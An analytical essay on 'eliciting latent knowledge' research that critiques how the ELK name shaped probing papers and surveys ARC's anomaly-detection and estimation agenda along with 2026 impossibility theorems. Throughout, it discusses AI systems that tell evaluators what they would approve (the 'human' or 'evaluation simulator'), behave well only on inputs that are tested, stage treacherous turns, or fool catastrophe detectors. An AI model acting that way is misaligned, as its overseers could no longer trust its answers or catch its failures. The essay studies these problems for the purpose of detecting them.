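### The name or ordinary overstatement

One way to estimate how much the name contributed is to imagine that Burns and colleagues had called their subject "answering yes-or-no questions without labels" and never mentioned ELK. Most of the criticism would still apply. They would still have used the test answers to orient the probe and emphasised a consistency condition that added little beyond the contrast pairs. Lipton and Steinhardt put the second fault in a separate category, failing to identify the source of an empirical gain. The heading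 about misleading prompts would be just as strong a claim.

If the paper did not promise to find latent knowledge, the complaint that accuracy does not measure it would disappear. Some of the mistaken predictions might disappear too. A reader who thinks of CCS as a first attempt at ELK has more reason to expect it to catch a lying AI than one who thinks of it as a way to answer film-review questions. Of the three reasons in the reply to the review, this is the only one the name could plausibly explain.

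The name could also have inflated claims indirectly, by bringing the CCS paper more attention. One commenter listed the recent publication of ARC's report first among the reasons CCS became so popular. This could have happened even if Burns and colleagues never called their method ELK, because their paper had "latent knowledge" in its title and came out a year after ARC's report. More attention would have meant more people misreading the results, even if the misreadings had ordinary causes.

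This explanation also fits the audit. Readers seem to have been most carried away by the CCS paper, which distinguished itself most clearly from ARC's problem. The quirky-models paper has ELK in its title but makes fairly modest claims in its abstract. If using the name were enough to inflate a paper's claims, we would expect the reverse. Five papers are too few to settle the matter, and CCS also had the advantage of being first. A better test would be to show researchers the same abstract with and without "eliciting latent knowledge" in it, then ask how well they expect the method to work on questions that nobody can check.

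### Whether qualifiers would help

The obvious remedy is to keep the name and add qualifiers that mark the difference, as the LessWrong reviewer did with "empirical, average-case" ELK. The qualifiers allowed the reviewer to say that the worst-case problem is probably very hard and simple probes are unlikely to solve it, but that probes might still work in the average case. Without them, those statements would seem to contradict each other.

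Few of the experimental papers have adopted the phrase "empirical ELK". The quirky-models paper uses it in an appendix on defining truth, but its title and abstract use "eliciting latent knowledge" without a qualifier. Paulo and colleagues also used the unqualified name in 2024, as did *MechELK* and Harris and colleagues in 2026. The theorists don't reliably use a qualifier either. *MechELK* appeared in May 2026 and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* in June, and someone who saw only the titles might think one group had built a framework for doing what another had found impossible.

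A paper's careful wording can get lost when other people cite it. Burns and colleagues wrote that ELK was a different kind of problem from theirs, yet *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) cites them as the source for the field of ELK. Lipton and Steinhardt describe the same problem in image recognition, where one group limited its claim of human-level performance to a particular benchmark, but popular articles kept saying that computers had surpassed human vision.

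The qualifiers also leave out the most important difference, which is that the researchers already knew the answers. "Empirical" means that someone ran an experiment, and "average-case" means that occasional failures are acceptable. A reader could reasonably take "average-case ELK" to mean a method that usually works on questions nobody can check, which is much more than these experiments have shown.

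A new name avoids this problem. When Cywiński and colleagues returned to models with secrets in October 2025, they called the task "secret elicitation". Their most effective techniques were to write the opening words of the model's reply and let the model complete it, which requires no access to its activations. Readers of that paper have no reason to think it solves a problem about knowledge beyond human understanding. But they may also never come across the human simulator, a warning that would be useful to anyone trying to extract secrets from a model. Lipton and Steinhardt thought that once a suggestive term has a technical meaning, later papers confuse readers whether they keep the term or replace it.

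A sentence in the abstract would probably do more than either remedy. Mallen and colleagues could have written that they knew the answer to every question and withheld some of those answers from the probe. That would describe a strength of their experiment and its main limitation in about 20 words, and readers who had never heard of ARC would understand it.

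## Whether work on the worst-case problem suffered

The broad use of "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK) could also have done harm by drawing researchers away from the worst-case problem, even if it misled no one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which posed that problem, changed direction after its contest, but it did so for its own reasons and before most of the experiments took place.

### ARC's new approach in 2022

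During 2022, ARC came to focus almost entirely on one idea from its 2021 report, examining why a predictor's outputs are consistent with one another. When the outputs show a diamond, for example, millions of pixels form a picture of it, several cameras show matching views from different angles, and the stone looks the same from one frame to the next. Something in the predictor's weights must produce this pattern, and ARC hoped that the explanation would involve the diamond itself.

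That required a definition of "explanation". Nobody expects to prove much about a large neural network, so ARC looked for something weaker than proof. In November 2022 it released a paper on formalizing the *presumption of independence*, a problem ARC called "currently central to our approach" to ELK. Mathematicians often estimate a quantity by treating its parts as unrelated until they notice a connection. For example, about one in 14 numbers near a million is prime, so if the primality of one number were independent of another's, a number and the number two above it would both be prime about one time in 200. But if the first is odd, so is the second, which doubles the estimate to one in 100, and further facts change it again. ARC wanted a formal theory of these revisable estimates that would also apply to neural networks.

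ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a post from the same month, described how explanations might then solve ELK. Developers collect many cases where the predicted video shows the diamond and the diamond is there. They find the explanation for this pattern, perhaps that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. When the AI proposes a new plan and the video again shows a diamond, they check whether the same explanation holds. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the video looks the same, but the explanation fails because the atoms were not stable. The method then raises an alarm, even if the owner doesn't understand how the theft happened.

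In practice a behaviour has many causes, and the training data may include some tampering that nobody noticed. ARC's provisional rule was to set a threshold slightly above the share of cases that tampering could account for, and to distrust any cause with a smaller share. In an invented example, the diamond looks safe in 97% of cases because nobody tries to steal it, in 2.9% because a trapdoor stops the thief, and in 0.1% because someone has tampered with the camera. With a threshold of 0.5%, the rule accepts the trapdoor and flags the tampering.

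It would also flag a clever new defence that never came up in training. ARC considered this a severe problem and sketched a repair that uses a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is safe, its presence is the single common cause of the camera and the plate agreeing, whereas if a robber has tampered with both, they agree without that cause. ARC set this repair aside until it had a better idea of what explanations would look like.

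Anomaly detection might also catch an AI that behaves well in training and turns against people later. That use soon became prominent. In the summary introducing an interview with ARC's Mark Xu, Filan (2023) presented anomaly detection as a possible warning of "treacherous turns" and did not mention ELK.

### What ARC said about experiments

Christiano, who wrote the November 2022 post, was "very excited about empirical work". Such work might lead to a method that keeps working as models grow, or to a practical one that works on real networks without that guarantee. ARC suggested several projects. In one, an attacker trains a model to misbehave on inputs with a hidden trigger, and researchers try to recognise those inputs from what happens inside the model. Another uses cases in which a language model can produce the same output for different reasons. When the model writes a story in which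 a character answers a question wrongly, it may lack the right answer, or it may have the answer but treat the character as not knowing it.

ARC also proposed toy versions of the SmartVault. In one, a robot pushes rocks and a diamond around a grid monitored by two cameras and a pressure plate, and after 200 steps a robber wakes up. Researchers would train a model to predict the sensor readings, then try to distinguish cases where the diamond stayed put from cases where something of the same colour and weight replaced it. Christiano expected ELK to be easy in these settings because nothing about them makes the human simulator easier to learn than the direct translator, so training a classifier on labelled examples should be enough. The interesting test was whether anomaly detection could solve them too.

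ARC thought that projects on anomaly detection were a better use of time than attacking ELK directly, because existing models "don't pose hard instances of ELK". The paper on contrast-consistent search (CCS) came out a few weeks later, and the quirky models a year after that. Labelled probes succeeded on the quirky models, as Christiano's argument would lead us to expect, so ARC had reason to treat that success as weak evidence about the strict problem. ARC still wanted more experiments, but aimed at a different target.

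### From explanations to estimates

ARC next worked on estimating how often a model will do something rare and dangerous. In its first experiments, on language models, methods that look inside the model beat random sampling. According to a summary of *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, the team then moved to theoretical work on simpler networks with random weights.

In 2025 ARC reorganised its research around beating random sampling. Its paper *Competing with sampling* supposes that developers have a detector that marks each output as catastrophic or harmless, and want to train a model until catastrophes almost never happen. If the detector fires only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, the chance of a catastrophe is 10^-18. Estimating that chance by random sampling would take about 10^18 samples, but someone who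 knows the detector's structure can estimate the three probabilities separately, with about three million samples in all, and multiply them.

ARC conjectures that every network has a short explanation that lets a "mechanistic" algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as well as sampling does, with about the same computation. ARC calls this the *matching sampling principle*. It has not formally defined "mechanistic", but roughly, the algorithm may not assume that inputs it hasn't examined behave like those it has. Suppose a network has a million possible inputs and outputs 1 on each of the 100 that researchers try. Sampling gives an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic algorithm that starts from an estimate of zero and has no explanation for the pattern adds only those 100 cases, which gives 0.0001. This caution is useful when a model may be deceptive, since a deceptive model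 would behave well on the inputs its testers were likely to try.

*Competing with sampling* mostly leaves a second obstacle for later. A model smarter than the catastrophe detector could fool it into passing a catastrophic output. This is the SmartVault problem with a detector in place of the person watching the video, and it is the part of ARC's plan closest to ELK.

By 2026 that part had become even less of a priority. Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC speaking only for himself, described a plan to record structure as it forms in a network during training, use it to estimate how often the network will fail catastrophically, and train the network to lower that estimate. Anomaly detection is an optional extra in this plan and "mostly on the back burner". Nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and Winer could not explain how it would work. He thought the most neglected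 part of the agenda was deciding what to align a model to. That includes distinguishing an AI that makes the world good from one that makes the user think the world is good, as ELK was meant to do.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director the same year. *returning to arc* explains the decision as a bet on finding mechanistic explanations of neural networks, using them to predict how a model will behave in new situations, and building those predictions into training. Christiano was confident that such explanations exist but thought the chance that finding them is practical was below 50%, and put ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. Neither Christiano's account of the plan nor Winer's uses the name ELK.

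ARC's home page lists beating random sampling as its current work and still refers readers to the 2021 report on ELK for its broader agenda and research method. But ARC now seems to do little direct work on how to train an honest reporter. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes ELK as an earlier stage of the agenda that made sense philosophically but was hard to turn into experiments on current models.

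The goal of solving the worst case has lasted better than the name "eliciting latent knowledge". *Heuristic explanations*, an entry on ARC's agenda in a 2025 survey of the field, lists the worst case as the target. But some of the problems ARC now works on concern the average case. Winer states the matching sampling principle for random networks, and hopes to treat a strange trained network as a typical member of some other family. ARC, too, has found it useful to start with an easier, average case.

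### The definition and theorems of 2026

Korbinian Friedl, Francis Rhys Ward and three co-authors returned to the original question in June 2026. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes the situation with a *causal influence diagram*, a network of variables with arrows showing which affect which. The variables include facts about the world, the AI's answer to a question, and the reward it receives in training. The reward can depend only on variables the developers can observe. To solve ELK, a training strategy must produce an AI that answers questions about any variable in the diagram, does its original task as well as possible in every situation, and is honest.

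Under this definition, an answer is *honest* if no other answer is more probable according to the AI's own model of the world, given what it has observed. It is *truthful* if it is correct. An AI that reports a mistaken belief is therefore honest without being truthful. This distinction resolves, at least in theory, the confusion between knowledge and truth in much of the experimental work. A drawback is that an AI that thinks there is a 51% chance that the diamond in a vault is safe can honestly tell the owner "safe" without mentioning the 49% chance that it isn't. Friedl and colleagues considered asking for probabilities instead, but chose plain assertions because they are simpler and closer to how chatbots talk.

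One paper proves that an AI which is capable enough, and observes enough to work out the answer, is honest exactly when it is truthful. Rewarding correct answers therefore seems like a way to make an AI honest, but that honesty may not carry over outside training. In the paper's example, a model learns to judge whether computer code is correct from examples labeled by a human engineer, then meets code with failures too subtle for the engineer to notice. Even if every training label was right, the model may have learned either to predict whether code is correct or to predict what the engineer would think of it. The paper calls the second outcome an *evaluation simulator*, which generalizes ARC's human simulator to any evaluator.

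Theorem 5.1 is about evaluators whose mistakes in training are predictable. Suppose, for illustration, that the engineer approves 80% of programs with a certain timing flaw. A capable model can recognise the flaw in such a program and predict that the engineer will probably approve it. It gets more reward by answering "correct", so any model that does as well as possible in training will be dishonest. If the engineer instead mislabels 5% of programs at random, the truth is still the best guess at the label, and honest answers still get the most reward. ARC had noticed in 2021 that labelling errors favour the simulator but set them aside. The theorem shows that predictable errors defeat any strategy that rewards agreement with the evaluator.

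Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. The proof restates ARC's argument about the two reporters as a comparison of two goals, giving the true answer and giving the evaluator's answer. Training rewards both equally, so a training strategy that does not distinguish between models with perfect records may produce the simulator.

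The theorem relies mostly on its assumption of indifference. If training could output any model with a perfect record, and the simulator has one, the conclusion nearly follows. The theorem also gives no probabilities. A strategy that produced an honest model 99 times out of 100 would be consistent with it, so it is not an argument against looking for methods that usually work.

The result matters more for the strict sense of "eliciting latent knowledge", because it shows which assumption a solution has to break. The paper's title is broader than its proof, which rules out a guarantee only from methods that judge a model by its behaviour.

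### What the theorems leave out

Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the AI describe the world with the same variables. This assumption sets aside ontology identification, the main subject of ARC's 2021 report. They admit that it is unclear what would count as an honest answer to a question about something that has no counterpart in the AI's model.

The assumption also removes one of ARC's reasons for pessimism, that a predictor's concepts get harder to translate as it grows. If everyone shares the same variables, there is little to translate, and a preference for simple models might favour the honest one. The theorem would not cover a strategy with that preference, because the strategy would no longer be indifferent. In this respect the paper formalises an easier problem than ARC's, and it still finds no guarantee for the simplest approach. It also covers only questions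 about the value of a single variable, not more general ones such as what caused what.

The other large omission is methods that read a model's internals. Friedl and colleagues mention interpretability-based feedback only as a subject for future work, but their proof implies that the theorem could still apply to one use of these methods and not to another. A probe could help the engineer judge answers and catch more faulty code. If the two together would still be wrong somewhere outside training, though, the model could learn to match their joint verdict, and the theorem would apply as before. Developers could also use the internals to choose between models that gave identical answers throughout training. That breaks the assumption of indifference, so the theorem would not apply.

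A method that the theorem doesn't cover can still fail. To choose between two models that give the same answers, developers would have to recognise honesty in the activations, and the search for a probe that does so runs into a similar ambiguity. Farquhar and colleagues' letter-counting probe had a perfect training score but did not track knowledge.

Cryptography raises a further difficulty. Winer notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from its code than from running it. If a model's weights could hide its workings like this, studying the finished network would, in the worst case, be no better than watching its behaviour. ARC proposes following the training process and recording each piece of structure as it appears, which its researchers think is necessary for probes that can withstand an adversary.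 The probing experiments on CCS and the quirky models read networks after training. This hardly matters for the loose sense of the term, because there is no obvious reason for ordinary training to scramble a network. But even a very good probe for finished models may not lead to a solution in the strict sense.

### Diverted attention or divided labour

Nobody seems to have argued at length that the experiments took people away from the worst-case problem, but a critic could make that case. Four and a half years passed between ARC's report and the 2026 definition, and Friedl and colleagues wrote that the field "has lacked a precise formal framework". *Heuristic explanations* put the number of people working full time on ARC's agenda at between one and ten. Christiano, in *returning to arc*, thought the safety community was undervaluing this kind of work. At least three winners of ARC's 2022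 contest went on to study how language models represent truth.

The first of these points is weaker than it looks, because Friedl and colleagues complain of missing theory but don't suggest that experiments displaced it. They cite the quirky models and a benchmark for detecting tampered measurements as work on different aspects of ELK, and they ask for more such work, including more models with hidden knowledge and studies of easy-to-hard generalization. ARC stated the problem formally in 2021, though without defining knowledge, and afterwards put its formal effort into defining explanations. That choice explains the missing theory more directly than anything the experimenters did.

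Christiano's complaint is about the whole field. He says most alignment research tries to shape how models generalise, prevent malicious behaviour or detect misalignment. ELK experiments are at most a small part of that, so if theorists lost recruits, they lost them mainly to other subjects. Christiano also thinks the large majority of alignment work should build scientific understanding, with a little effort going to fundamentally new methods. Someone with that view would expect a group like ARC to be small, though not as small as it has been.

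The timing counts most heavily against the critic. LessWrong's topic page for ELK lists 109 posts from December 2021 to April 2026:

| Period | Posts listed under ELK |
| --- | --- |
| December 2021 | 3 |
| January–March 2022 | 24 |
| April–June 2022 | 9 |
| July–September 2022 | 9 |
| October–December 2022 | 14 |
| 2023 | 20 |
| 2024 | 11 |
| 2025 | 14 |
| January–April 2026 | 5 |

The number of posts fell by more than half after ARC's contest ended, months before the CCS paper appeared. The end of the prize money explains this drop in proposals for the strict problem better than competition from work that didn't yet exist. A critic might still see experiments taking over the topic in the later posts, since half of the 14 posts at the end of 2022 date from the day the paper reached the forum or later, and at least eight of the 20 from 2023 are about CCS. The list is only a rough guide, because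 forum users choose the tags and a post can represent an afternoon's thought or a year's research.

ARC's staffing gives little support to the idea that experiments caused a shortage of researchers. ARC paused hiring for its theory team in January 2024, which suggests that applicants were not the bottleneck then, though money or time to train people might have been. David Matolcsi worked there for a little over a year and wrote *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* in 2025 to explain a growing scepticism about the agenda. By 2026 ARC was recruiting again and expected to grow quickly. It was also running another public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, with the competition platform AIcrowd. Entrants try to improve ARC's algorithms for estimating the outputs of random networks.

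The kinder interpretation is that theorists and experimenters divided the labour. That would require each side to use the other's results, and the clearest examples are of experimenters using theory. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) used quirky models, which came from the looser work, to test an idea from ARC's stricter work. The detectors did well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks, and the paper concluded that the techniques might suit only low-stakes uses.

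There is much less sign that experimental results have influenced the theoretical work. Winer gives anomaly detection low priority because nobody can state it as a conjecture, and cites no experiment. The theorems of 2026 don't depend on any experimental result either. This looks more like two groups working in parallel, with one borrowing from the other, than a planned division of labour.

The shared name may have helped work on the worst-case problem early on. A reviewer credited ARC's report with focusing a great deal of attention on one problem at once, and with giving people a better sense of how slow progress on such problems is. The reviewer also described ELK as still unsolved.

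There is little evidence on staff and money. The survey's range of one to ten people covers ARC's agenda, not everyone working on the strict problem, and there seem to be no published figures for spending on either kind of ELK research. The contest's winners would be the most useful people to ask, since the later work of only a few is easy to trace. Asking the rest what they worked on next, and whether the experiments influenced that choice, would test the claim of diversion more directly than counting posts.
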